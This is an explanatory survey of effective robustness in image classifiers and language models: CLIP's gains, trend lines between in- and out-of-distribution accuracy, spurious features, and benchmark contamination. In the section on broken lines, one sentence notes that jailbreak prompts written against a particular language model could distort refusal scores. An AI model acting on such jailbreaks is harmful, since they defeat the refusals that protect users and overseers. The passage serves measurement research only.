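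Exact copies probably explain little. But a model can also do well on sketches, for example, because its training data contained many other sketches, and then sketches are not really OOD for it. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP, whose training data contained almost nothing like the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set, recognised only 88% of them, fewer than a very simple classifier that works on raw pixels. In their view, CLIP does little to solve the problem of unfamiliar data and mostly avoids it by training on data that leave few things unfamiliar.

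### What accounts for CLIP's gain

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, and Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the class descriptions used in testing, and the contrastive training objective (which trains the model to tell matching captions from mismatched ones). They could dismiss the number of images because earlier experiments had changed the size of a training set without moving models off the line.

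To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They then trained a CLIP model on the photographs and this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs and their class labels. On most shifts the two models followed the same trend, and neither was nearly as robust as the original CLIP. Starting the new CLIP model from the original's text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

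Fang and colleagues next trained a network on the kind of images that makes CLIP robust, but with almost none of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. CLIP models trained on this collection lie above the ImageNet line. They first trained the network on the photographs alone, then taught it the ImageNet classes using the 11% of photographs whose captions contained exactly one class name. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained with all of the captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

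The class descriptions did not explain the effective robustness either. In more than a hundred trials with different wordings, some wordings raised ρ, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Networks trained on ImageNet with other contrastive objectives showed little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training images are the main cause, and that captions help indirectly by making it easy to collect varied images without labelling them.

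These experiments are good evidence that the images matter, but weaker evidence that their diversity is what matters, since YFCC and ImageNet differ in many ways. The YFCC models were also much less accurate than the original CLIP, so applying the explanation to CLIP means extrapolating to much higher accuracy. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

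A rival explanation is that CLIP is robust because it never trained on ImageNet. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tested a network trained on Google's labelled images, without captions. They matched its classes to ImageNet's without further training. Its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points below CLIP's, but its effective robustness was as high. They took this as a sign that zero-shot use is a large part of the reason for CLIP's robustness.

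But zero-shot use alone can't make a model robust. According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), zero-shot CLIP models are not robust if they were trained on the ImageNet photographs with Flickr captions. The two explanations are compatible if training on varied images puts a model above the line and later training on ImageNet moves it back down.

### How fine-tuning removes the gain

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on data for a particular task. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned networks on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 and measured effective robustness, ρ, after every pass through the data. Networks pretrained on a large dataset rose above the line, peaked partway through fine-tuning, and then fell back toward it. On ImageNetV2, they had no effective robustness left by the end.

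Networks trained from random initialization never rose much above the line, although they passed through the same range of accuracies, so being partly trained is not enough to produce the peak. The peak was higher for larger networks and for those pretrained on larger and more varied data.

Radford and colleagues saw a similar loss in CLIP. They kept its image network fixed and trained a linear classifier on the network's outputs for the labelled ImageNet training photographs. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%. Accuracy also rose on ImageNetV2, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and by 3.8 on ObjectNet. Average accuracy over all seven test sets fell slightly, and CLIP lost almost all of its advantage over earlier models with the same ImageNet accuracy.

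CLIP's average OOD accuracy hardly changed. Its effective robustness, ρ, fell because its ID accuracy rose, which raised the OOD accuracy the line predicted. In Andreassen and colleagues' experiments, ρ fell while ID and OOD accuracy were both still rising. Someone who only cares about accuracy on the shifted images should keep training in that case, even though ρ is falling.

Fine-tuning does not always remove all of a model's effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues found that a network that had lost all of it on ImageNetV2 still had some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. *Interpreting CLIP* also reports that fine-tuning on ImageNet lowers CLIP's robustness but leaves a significant part of it. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep the whole gain, but none gave both high effective robustness and high ID accuracy.

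They also found that at their peak, the networks correctly classified 10% of the photographs that every other model in the comparison got wrong. Mania and Sra had attributed the line to different models succeeding on the same photographs, and this is less true of the networks that left the line.

### Which test set counts as in-distribution

All of these comparisons put ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis. Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, object that using a single in-distribution test set is unfair when the models have learned from different data. The ImageNet test set is in-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet but not for one trained on YFCC, so the YFCC network's ImageNet accuracy may understate its skill. The ImageNet line then predicts a low accuracy under shift, which the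 network can exceed without being especially robust.

Using YFCC photographs as the ID test set reverses the problem, because the networks trained on ImageNet now have the handicap. Shi and colleagues found that the two choices led to contradictory conclusions. They propose using both test sets at once. Each model becomes a point in three dimensions, with its two ID accuracies as the horizontal coordinates and its OOD accuracy as the height. Its expected OOD accuracy then depends on both ID accuracies:

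ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_A(f), acc_B(f)).

Suppose two networks, A and B, both score 50% on a shifted test set. A scores 60% on ImageNet and 40% on YFCC, while B scores 40% on ImageNet and 60% on YFCC. B looks more robust if only ImageNet counts as ID, and A looks more robust if only YFCC does. If β weights the two ID accuracies equally, the networks tie.

This correction needs a test set from each collection of training data. The data behind the original CLIP are proprietary, so outsiders can't draw a test set from them. CLIP still loses less accuracy under these shifts than ImageNet-trained models with the same ImageNet accuracy, but the objection makes it harder to say how much of that difference is robustness. Some of it may arise because the horizontal axis, ImageNet accuracy, is a poor measure of how CLIP performs on data like its own training data.

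### Dividing instead of subtracting

Some researchers use the term "effective robustness" for a different formula. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) defines it as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, the share of a model's accuracy that remains after the shift. This ratio does not remove the effect of ID accuracy. On the ImageNetV2 line of Recht and colleagues, a model with 60% ID accuracy should get 46.4% on the new photographs, and a model with 80% should get 68.6%. Two models with exactly these scores both have a residual of zero, but their ratios are 0.77 and 0.86, so the more accurate model looks more robust.

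Ponnock's experiments show how much this can matter. Ponnock trained small networks, called students, to copy the attention maps of a trained teacher network while learning to classify photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Attention maps record which parts of an image a network draws on as it processes each part. Most runs stopped automatically once ID accuracy seemed to have levelled off. One student stopped after 145 passes through the data, with 82.5% ID accuracy and a ratio of 0.437 averaged over four natural shifts. When Ponnock let the same run continue to 300 passes, it reached 88.5% ID accuracy and a ratio of 0.490.

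Across fifteen such runs, the ratio correlated at +0.978 with the number of passes before stopping, so longer training seemed to make the students more robust. When Ponnock recalculated the scores as residuals from a probit line, the correlation became negative for each of three reference sets.

| Definition of effective robustness | Models used to fit the line | Correlation with length of training |
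|---|---|---|
| Ratio | None | +0.978 |
| Residual | All 24 final models | −0.56 |
| Residual | Fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch | −0.85 |
| Residual | The same, plus three attention-copying students | −0.69 |

The students became more accurate on shifted images as training went on, but their OOD accuracy rose more slowly than the line predicted from the rise in their ID accuracy. This agrees with the late decline that Andreassen and colleagues saw in fine-tuning. The comparison between training methods also depended on the measure. Students that started from the teacher's settings and were then fine-tuned had higher ratios than the attention-copying students in all three matched pairs of runs, but the attention-copying students had higher residuals in two of the three.

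The residual figures are rough. Ponnock added them at the final review, after planning the main analysis around the ratio, and 24 models with ID accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3% are too few and too similar to determine a trend line precisely. Changing only the reference set produced values from −0.56 to −0.85. But all of them were negative, so the conclusion that longer training brings more robustness holds for the ratio but not for the residual.

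Ponnock's main comparisons avoid the difficulty because they are between models with equal or nearly equal ID accuracy. Dividing two OOD accuracies by the same number, or subtracting the same expected value from both, leaves them in the same order.

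## Distribution shifts where the line bends, splits or disappears

Effective robustness depends on a trend line that gives a sensible expected OOD accuracy for each model. Some distribution shifts have no such line. A least-squares fit still returns a line, and its residuals look the same as valid ones in a table of results, so the problem is usually visible only in the scatter plot.

### Tumour images from a new hospital

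In Camelyon17, a classifier has to decide whether a small image of tissue from a breast cancer patient contains tumour tissue. The OOD images come from a hospital that supplied none of the training images and that stains and scans its samples differently. Among Miller and colleagues' models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%.

Random variation in training does not fully explain the spread, which remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not reduce it. Strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) narrowed it considerably but did not remove it. Another possible cause is that images from the same slide resemble each other, so the test set has fewer independent examples than its size suggests. When Miller and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-10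 by making a test set from altered copies of a few photographs, OOD accuracy became more variable. Doing the same to the training set had a much smaller effect.

If ID accuracy hardly predicts OOD accuracy, the fitted line is nearly flat and gives almost the same expected score to every model. Subtracting that score from each model's OOD accuracy therefore ranks the models in roughly the same order as OOD accuracy alone. A large residual is also less meaningful than usual, since a model 15 points above the line would be extraordinary on ImageNetV2 but is unremarkable here.

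### Noise that affects some classifiers more than others

Miller and colleagues also added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test photographs. With isotropic Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel independently and by the same typical amount, the line fitted poorly (R² = 0.44). When the noise had the same covariance as the photographs, meaning that its pixel values varied by the same amounts and tended to rise and fall together in the same way, R² rose to 0.93.

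The Gaussian setting in which Miller and colleagues proved that a line must appear suggests a reason. In that setting the examples of a class scatter equally in all directions. Suppose instead that they have a covariance Σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ)), where θᵀΣθ is the variance of its total. Isotropic noise with standard deviation s adds s²‖θ‖² to that variance, which multiplies the probit of accuracy by

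1 / √(1 + s²‖θ‖² / θᵀΣθ).

This factor acts as the slope, and it now differs between classifiers. It is smallest for classifiers that rely on directions in which the data vary little, because even a little noise is large relative to that variation. If the noise has covariance cΣ, the factor is 1/√(1 + c) for every classifier and the line returns.

In a hypothetical dataset, each example consists of two numbers, whose standard deviations within a class are 1 and 0.1. Classifier A uses only the first number and classifier B only the second, and both start at 90% accuracy.

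| Noise added | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Standard deviation 0.5 on both numbers | 87% | 60% |
| Standard deviation 0.5 on the first, 0.05 on the second | 87% | 87% |

In this example, a residual measures how little a classifier depends on faint signals. Miller and colleagues report that ridge regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, makes classifiers more robust in this setting. But covariance can't fully explain the results on real photographs, because even the matched noise gave a looser fit than artificial fog did. Each type of image damage also followed a straighter line on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which Miller and colleagues don't explain.

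The line also breaks if an adversary who knows a classifier's weights chooses a shift in the direction directly opposite to them. With the values used earlier (a slope of 0.7 and β/(γσ) = 0.5), the deviation on the probit scale is then the full 0.5 in any number of dimensions. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy falls to 65% instead of the expected 82%, while one with the same ID accuracy but weights orthogonal to the first's still reaches 82%. Jailbreak prompts written against a particular language model could distort refusal scores in a similar way.

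### Separate lines for pretrained models

On the wildlife-camera photographs (iWildCam), networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different trend line from networks trained from scratch. A single line fitted through two such groups runs between them, so most models in the upper group get positive residuals and most in the lower group get negative ones. The residual then mainly reflects which group a model belongs to.

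Fitting a separate line to each group solves this, but it also removes any benefit of pretraining from the scores. One would fit the line to models trained from scratch to measure what pretraining adds, and to pretrained models to compare them with each other. Even separate lines may not be enough, because the trend among the fine-tuned iWildCam networks also seemed to change with weight decay, a training setting that keeps the weights small.

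Pretraining does not always create a second line. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 or on satellite images, the networks stayed on the same line as those trained from scratch. The researchers conjecture that pretraining on ImageNet makes a network better at handling varied camera angles, which would help with images from new wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above.

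Fine-tuning also affects which line a model falls on. ImageNet networks tested on CIFAR-10 photographs with no further training, and allowed to choose only among the relevant classes, formed yet another line. Their accuracy was still lower on the re-collected test set than on the original, but the gap was smaller than for the other lines. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from fitting the ID training data, and part from the new photographs being harder.

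### Trends that bend

ImageNet-A contains only labelled photographs from Flickr and other sites that one network, a ResNet-50, got wrong. Taori and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ImageNet and found a sharp bend at ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy. Models below that point scored close to the 0.5% expected by chance with 200 classes. Above it, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

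The weaker models' low scores are consistent with Mania and Sra's finding that a weaker classifier rarely succeeds where a stronger one fails. Removing every photograph that ResNet-50 classifies correctly also removes most of those that weaker models classify correctly. A single straight line fitted to the plot is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, where ResNet-50 is, so ResNet-50 gets a negative residual because of how the makers chose the photographs. Taori and colleagues instead fitted two line segments that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy.

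Swag, a test of common sense, is a similar case in language. Its items were also filtered to remove those that existing models could answer. At publication, the best model scored 59%, against 85% for a human expert. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%. This kind of filtering can produce a test that is hard only for the models available at the time, and a trend line fitted to those models would make later ones look exceptionally robust.

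The line bends more gently in OOD detection (flagging images of unknown classes). Hendrycks and Mazeika saw anomaly detection, which includes this task, improve along with ImageNet accuracy. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods, each with 21 detection methods and eight sets of unfamiliar images. Among versions up to the standard one's accuracy of 76.19%, detection improved with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Among more accurate versions the correlation was −0.082, and across all the models it was 0.04.

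Detection improves with accuracy among the less accurate models, although the overall figure shows almost no relationship. Many of these models had also gone through adversarial training, so the rise may partly reflect that method. Among the more accurate models, −0.082 is so close to zero that detection is better described as levelling off than as getting worse. The decline was clear for some detection methods and absent for others. Krumpl and colleagues attribute it to training techniques such as MixUp, which blends training photographs together. These techniques raise accuracy but narrow the range of a network's internal signals, so the signals for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. A trend fitted to ordinary networks may therefore fail for more accurate ones trained in a new way.

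### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy

A trend can also slope downward. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, returned to Camelyon17 with ten networks that differed only in their random starting values. They retrained just the last layer of each network for one to ten passes through the data, using ten further random starts, which gave 1,000 models.

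Among models from the same network, OOD accuracy tended to fall as ID accuracy rose. The differences in ID accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues trained another 24,000 last layers with a method that pushes each one to rely on different features. Among these models, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the models trained for ten passes, the plot showed a vertical strip instead of falling trends. The wide scatter that Miller and colleagues found on Camelyon17 may therefore hide some falling trends at different heights. Teney and colleagues also found falling trends, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. On two of these, the pass with the highest ID accuracy clearly differed from the pass with the highest OOD accuracy. Keeping only the models with the best ID accuracy would discard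 the most robust ones.

The usual cause is a spurious correlation, a link between some feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives an example from X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of these X-rays show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a model learned to look for the tube. Such a model could miss patients who have not yet had treatment.

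Suppose looking at the lungs gives the right answer on 85% of the X-rays in any dataset. Looking for a tube gives the right answer on 95% of X-rays like those in the training data, but on only 50% of X-rays taken before treatment.

| X-rays the model decides by the tube | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Half | 90% | 67.5% |
| All | 95% | 50% |

These models lie on a straight, downward-sloping line, so they all have a residual of zero, including the one that ignores the tube. A model with 90% ID accuracy and 75% OOD accuracy would have a residual of +7.5, even though it is 10 points less accurate on untreated patients than the model that ignores the tube. Teney and colleagues proved that, in a simple linear model, using one more spurious feature lowers the ID error and raises the OOD error if the feature's link to the answer changes enough between the ID and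 OOD data.

### How wrong labels can reverse the trend

Spurious features alone do not always produce a falling line. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a spurious clue to the label. With correct labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. They then corrupted each training label with probability 0.5. Among networks that memorised all the corrupted labels, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. Among networks whose training was stopped early, or that were too small or too constrained to memorise everything, the two still rose together, though less clearly.

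The content of a mislabelled image doesn't explain its label, so to reproduce the label a network has to use nuisance features, which are details irrelevant to the task that happen to distinguish that image. The network gives each detail a small weight, which does little harm on in-distribution data. If a distribution shift changes many of these details at once, their small effects can add up and outweigh the features that are relevant to the task.

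Sanyal and colleagues made this precise for linear classifiers. Let k be the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, with weights between τ and M in size. The shift moves these features at random, with a spread of at most σ each, and on average it pushes against the weights by γ per unit of weight. Let C be the largest total that the classifier gives to any example it labels positive. If kτγ is at least C, the shift makes the classifier change its answer on such an example with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

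Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

For example, suppose every nuisance weight has size 0.1, with γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2. With 50 nuisance features, the lower bound on the probability of a changed answer is 22%. With 100, it is 99%, because the average push grows from 2.5 to 5 while the opposing evidence is still at most 2.

More training data may not help when some labels are wrong. If 1% of labels are wrong, a training set of 10,000 examples contains 100 wrong labels and a set of one million contains 10,000, and the network has to memorise them all. In simulations with noisy labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger training sets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. The satellite experiment used far more label noise than a carefully checked dataset would contain, so it shows that a reversal is possible but is weak evidence of how common reversals are.

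### A rising line can hide a falling one

ID and OOD accuracy can be positively correlated over a whole test set but negatively correlated within a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each one got right. They searched for subsets on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images. On one set of wildlife photographs, it was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000.

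The table gives the largest subset they found in each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| OOD test set | Examples | Largest subset with a falling trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon17, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Camelyon17, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
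| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The negative correlations also appeared in models that were not used in the search for them, which suggests that they were not just chance findings. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the examples that most models got wrong, so difficulty alone does not explain the result.

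It is less clear what the selected examples have in common. In the X-ray subset, 68% of the images had a label for a less common condition of the lung's lining, compared with 61% overall. Automatically generated descriptions of the photographs showed no consistent common feature. Salaudeen and colleagues also count any correlation above 0.3 as accuracy-on-the-line, which allows a much looser fit than the R² of 0.99 on ImageNetV2. Their results therefore give more reason to distrust loose trends than tight ones.

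In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a distribution shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy-on-the-line disappears under those conditions. Most of the popular OOD datasets they checked still show the line. They conclude that these datasets are misspecified as tests of spurious correlation, because the shift doesn't make relying on spurious features harmful. According to Stanford HAI, they advise preferring benchmarks without the line.

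If this argument is right, the datasets on which effective robustness is easiest to calculate are poor places to look for models that avoid shortcuts. ImageNetV2 is still useful for measuring how models cope with newly collected photographs. A missing line also doesn't prove that a test is good at exposing shortcuts, because isotropic noise alone can break the line.

A line can also fit well because some models fail by giving everyone the same answer. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether American workers earn more than $50,000 a year, using text descriptions that a language model had turned into lists of numbers. Many classifiers gave the same answer for everyone, and the paper found that these could inflate R². If 65% of people in one state and 80% in another earn $50,000 or less, a classifier that always predicts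 a low income scores 65% in the first state and 80% in the second. All such classifiers fall at the same point on the plot, and a line from there to the working models can fit well even if the working models follow no trend among themselves.

### What to check in the scatter plot

Before calculating a residual, plot every reference model on probit or logit axes and check the following.

1. **Broken models.** Remove models that give the same answer to every input, and see whether the trend survives without them.
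2. **Range.** The reference models should cover the ID accuracy of the model being scored, with some room on both sides. Teney and colleagues criticise a benchmark whose makers tuned every model to 98–99% ID accuracy and then reported no correlation, which a plot that narrow could hardly have shown.
3. **Groups.** Colour the points by pretraining data, training method and number of passes through the data. If the colours form separate lines, a single fit will mix up the groups.
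4. **Direction.** The trend should rise, both overall and within each group. If it falls, compare OOD accuracies directly.
5. **Bends.** Plot the residuals of the reference models against their ID accuracy. If they are mostly positive at both ends and negative in the middle, or the reverse, a straight line is the wrong shape.
6. **Scatter.** Include repeated training runs of the same model. A residual no larger than the differences between those runs is not evidence of robustness.
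7. **Filtering.** Mark any model whose mistakes helped decide which examples went into the test set, and look for a bend at its accuracy.
8. **Subsets.** Draw the plot again for each meaningful part of the OOD data, such as each hospital or medical condition, because a good average can hide a part where the more accurate models do worse.

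## Whether language models follow a line on the same task

Nearly all of the trend lines so far relate two accuracies of image classifiers. Plotting a safety score against a capability score changes both quantities at once. A smaller step is to test whether language models also follow a line when the task stays the same and only the data changes.

### Four new test sets for SQuAD

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) tests reading comprehension. Each item has a passage from Wikipedia and a question whose answer is a stretch of words in that passage. The F1 score measures how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in a correct answer, so a partly right answer earns partial credit.

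A year before *Accuracy on the Line*, some of the same researchers built four new test sets for SQuAD. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) repeated SQuAD's original procedure on new Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They ran more than 100 models from the public SQuAD leaderboard on all four sets. For a human baseline, they answered about 1,000 questions per set themselves, after practising on 500 others.

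| New test set | Average model drop (F1 points) | Human drop | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The lines fit about as well as those for images when the text barely changes, and less well when it changes a lot. These slopes and fits are on percentage axes; on probit axes, the R² for Amazon rises to 0.94. Better models lost less on Amazon reviews, as the slope of 1.36 implies. An early model called BiDAF fell 21.0 points from 77.2, while XLNet-123 fell 9.2 from 94.9.

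People were well above the line. They and the best model, XLNet, both scored 95.1 on SQuAD, but on the Amazon questions people scored 92.1 and XLNet scored 81.7. So it was possible to answer the Amazon questions well.

XLNet also had an unusual residual on the New York Times set, where it lost nearly 10 points, far more than other versions of XLNet with similar SQuAD scores. Its exact-match rate fell by about 40 points, which suggests that it often found roughly the right words but started or ended the answer in the wrong place. The drop remained after Miller and colleagues normalised the punctuation.

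### Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned models

The leaderboard models had all been trained on SQuAD. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) added models trained on little or none of it in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They tested over 350 models, using SQuAD as the ID test set and 15 other question-answering datasets as OOD test sets. They fitted the trend line on logit axes to only the fully fine-tuned models, then compared the other models with it.

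| How the model learned the task | Position relative to the line |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all of SQuAD, with a new output layer that marks where the answer starts and ends | On it (these models define the line) |
| The same, with training methods meant to add robustness | On it |
| Fine-tuning on 16 to 1,024 examples, with the new output layer | Close to it |
| Fine-tuning on 16 to 1,024 examples, writing the answer as ordinary text | Above it |
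| In-context learning (one or four solved examples in the prompt, no further training) | Well above it |
| Zero-shot (only the passage and the question) | Well above it |

Effective robustness depended on how the model was adapted to SQuAD, while the type of network and its size made little difference. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on more examples, SQuAD scores rose and effective robustness fell, much as CLIP lost its advantage when trained further on ImageNet.

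The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, but their OOD scores were similar, so the in-context models' advantage did not make them better on new text. One possible reason is that fine-tuning teaches a model SQuAD's conventions, such as how much detail an answer should include, which help little on other datasets. Shi and colleagues' objection applies here too, since SQuAD is not really in-distribution for a model that never trained on it.

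Some datasets also differed from the averages. On SearchQA, which uses Jeopardy! questions, most zero-shot and in-context models had no advantage. On DROP, the trend bent upward at a SQuAD score of about 70.

### Robustness to rewording

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) relate performance to a different kind of robustness, measured on the same questions. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets, from film-review sentiment (IMDB) to graduate-level science (GPQA). They asked each question in 24 ways, combining two phrasings, two or four solved examples, three levels of random noise in the prompt, and two temperatures (settings for how random the output is). A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

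They plotted one point for each pair of model and dataset and regressed robustness on performance. The slope was 1.05, and performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. They conclude that robustness comes mostly from mastering a task and that measuring it separately may deserve less effort.

Part of the link between accuracy and consistency is arithmetic, since a model that is always right is also always consistent. To allow for this, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues computed a random baseline, in which a model's chance of success is the same on every question and in every configuration. Under this baseline, a model with 97% accuracy would be right all 24 times on 0.97²⁴, or 48%, of questions, and a model with 80% accuracy on less than 1%. Real models were much more consistent than the baseline. On IMDB, they were consistent on 81–94% of questions, compared with 33–54% for the baseline.

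But models can easily beat this baseline, because it treats all questions as equally hard. Suppose a model knows the answers to some four-option questions and guesses the rest at random each time. If it knows half the answers, its accuracy is 62.5% and its consistency is about 50%. If it knows 80%, its accuracy is 85% and its consistency is 80%. Such models lie on a straight line with a slope of 1.33, although their only robustness comes from knowing answers. A slope slightly above 1 is therefore unsurprising.

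The 92.4% also mixes easy and hard datasets. All nine models scored 95–97% on IMDB, but they averaged 45% on GPQA. About 87% of the variation in performance is between datasets, and only 13% is between models on the same dataset. Accuracy-on-the-line concerns models on the same dataset, and the study includes a clear counterexample to it. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b performed within a point of each other, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%.

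A model can also score as consistent by failing every time. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reanalysed a separate benchmark of questions about tables, which measures robustness by how little a model's score on a question varies. By that measure, the most robust model on the financial questions was Llama 3.1 8B, which got 4% of them right.

### Whether one residual predicts another

If effective robustness is a general trait, a model that does better than expected on one OOD test set should tend to do so on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues tested this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned four sizes of the OPT language model and three of OLMo2 on small samples from either SNLI or MNLI, two standard datasets. At several checkpoints during training, they tested each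 model on the dataset it was fine-tuned on and on seven OOD test sets.

They then calculated the partial correlation between each pair of OOD test sets, controlling for ID accuracy. Wang and colleagues did the same for safety tests, but their data points were checkpoints, not separate models.

The correlations followed no general pattern. The same two test sets could be strongly positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another. The correlations did not strengthen with model size, and training on SNLI rather than MNLI made no consistent difference. Raw scores also varied between test sets. For example, OPT 30B fine-tuned on SNLI scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, a set of deceptively similar sentences where guessing gets 50%.

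Noise probably explains some of the disorder in these correlations. OPT models scored 50–52% on WNLI, another of the test sets, and residuals from scores near chance are unlikely to correlate with much. But OLMo2 32B scored above chance on every test set, and its correlations had no clear pattern either. The larger limitation is that ups and downs within one training run may behave differently from lasting differences between models. Even so, the result is a reason not to call a model robust because of a good residual on a single test set. Taori and colleagues found something similar for images: robustness to corrupted photographs was little help in predicting robustness on ImageNetV2.

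### What "in-distribution" means after training on the web

A model fine-tuned on SQuAD has an obvious ID test set, but a chatbot doesn't, because its developer trained it on a large part of the web and then on further data that outsiders usually can't inspect. No test set is a random sample of all that. The training data may even include the test questions, which is known as contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) checked 513 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, and classed 13.8% as contaminated. When the researchers reworded 100 MMLU questions to refer to things indirectly, six models' scores fell by 7.0 points on average.

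Contamination can look like a lack of robustness. Suppose two models can each solve 70% of new arithmetic problems, but one has memorised enough of an old test to score 78% on it. If the trend line predicts equal scores on the old and new tests, the clean model has a residual of zero and the contaminated one has a residual of −8 percentage points, because memorisation inflated its old-test score, which is plotted on the horizontal axis.

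Miller and colleagues compared models' scores on SQuAD's public development set with their scores on its hidden test set. Three models were off the line, and their developers had trained all three on the development set.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for the same effect in GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from a language model, and matched the two sets on number of solution steps and size of answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was no harder.

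The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Most versions of the Phi and Mistral models lost accuracy, while the strongest models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, lost little or none. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8k, also scored about the same on both. Phi-2 dropped 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems, so it had not merely memorised answers.

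Memorisation explains only part of the gap. Models that gave GSM8k's text a higher probability, a sign that they had seen it, tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, one of the models with the largest gaps, gave the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about the solutions leaked in through its reward model, which scores answers during training. The Llemma models gave the text a high probability but had almost no gap. Developers may also widen the gap by training on problems similar to the benchmark's, or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it.

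### Contamination in newer models

Contamination matters less for comparisons if every model has about the same amount. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 models on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.997 between the two rankings. Shared contamination moves the whole trend line, so a model's residual changes only when contamination is unequal across models.

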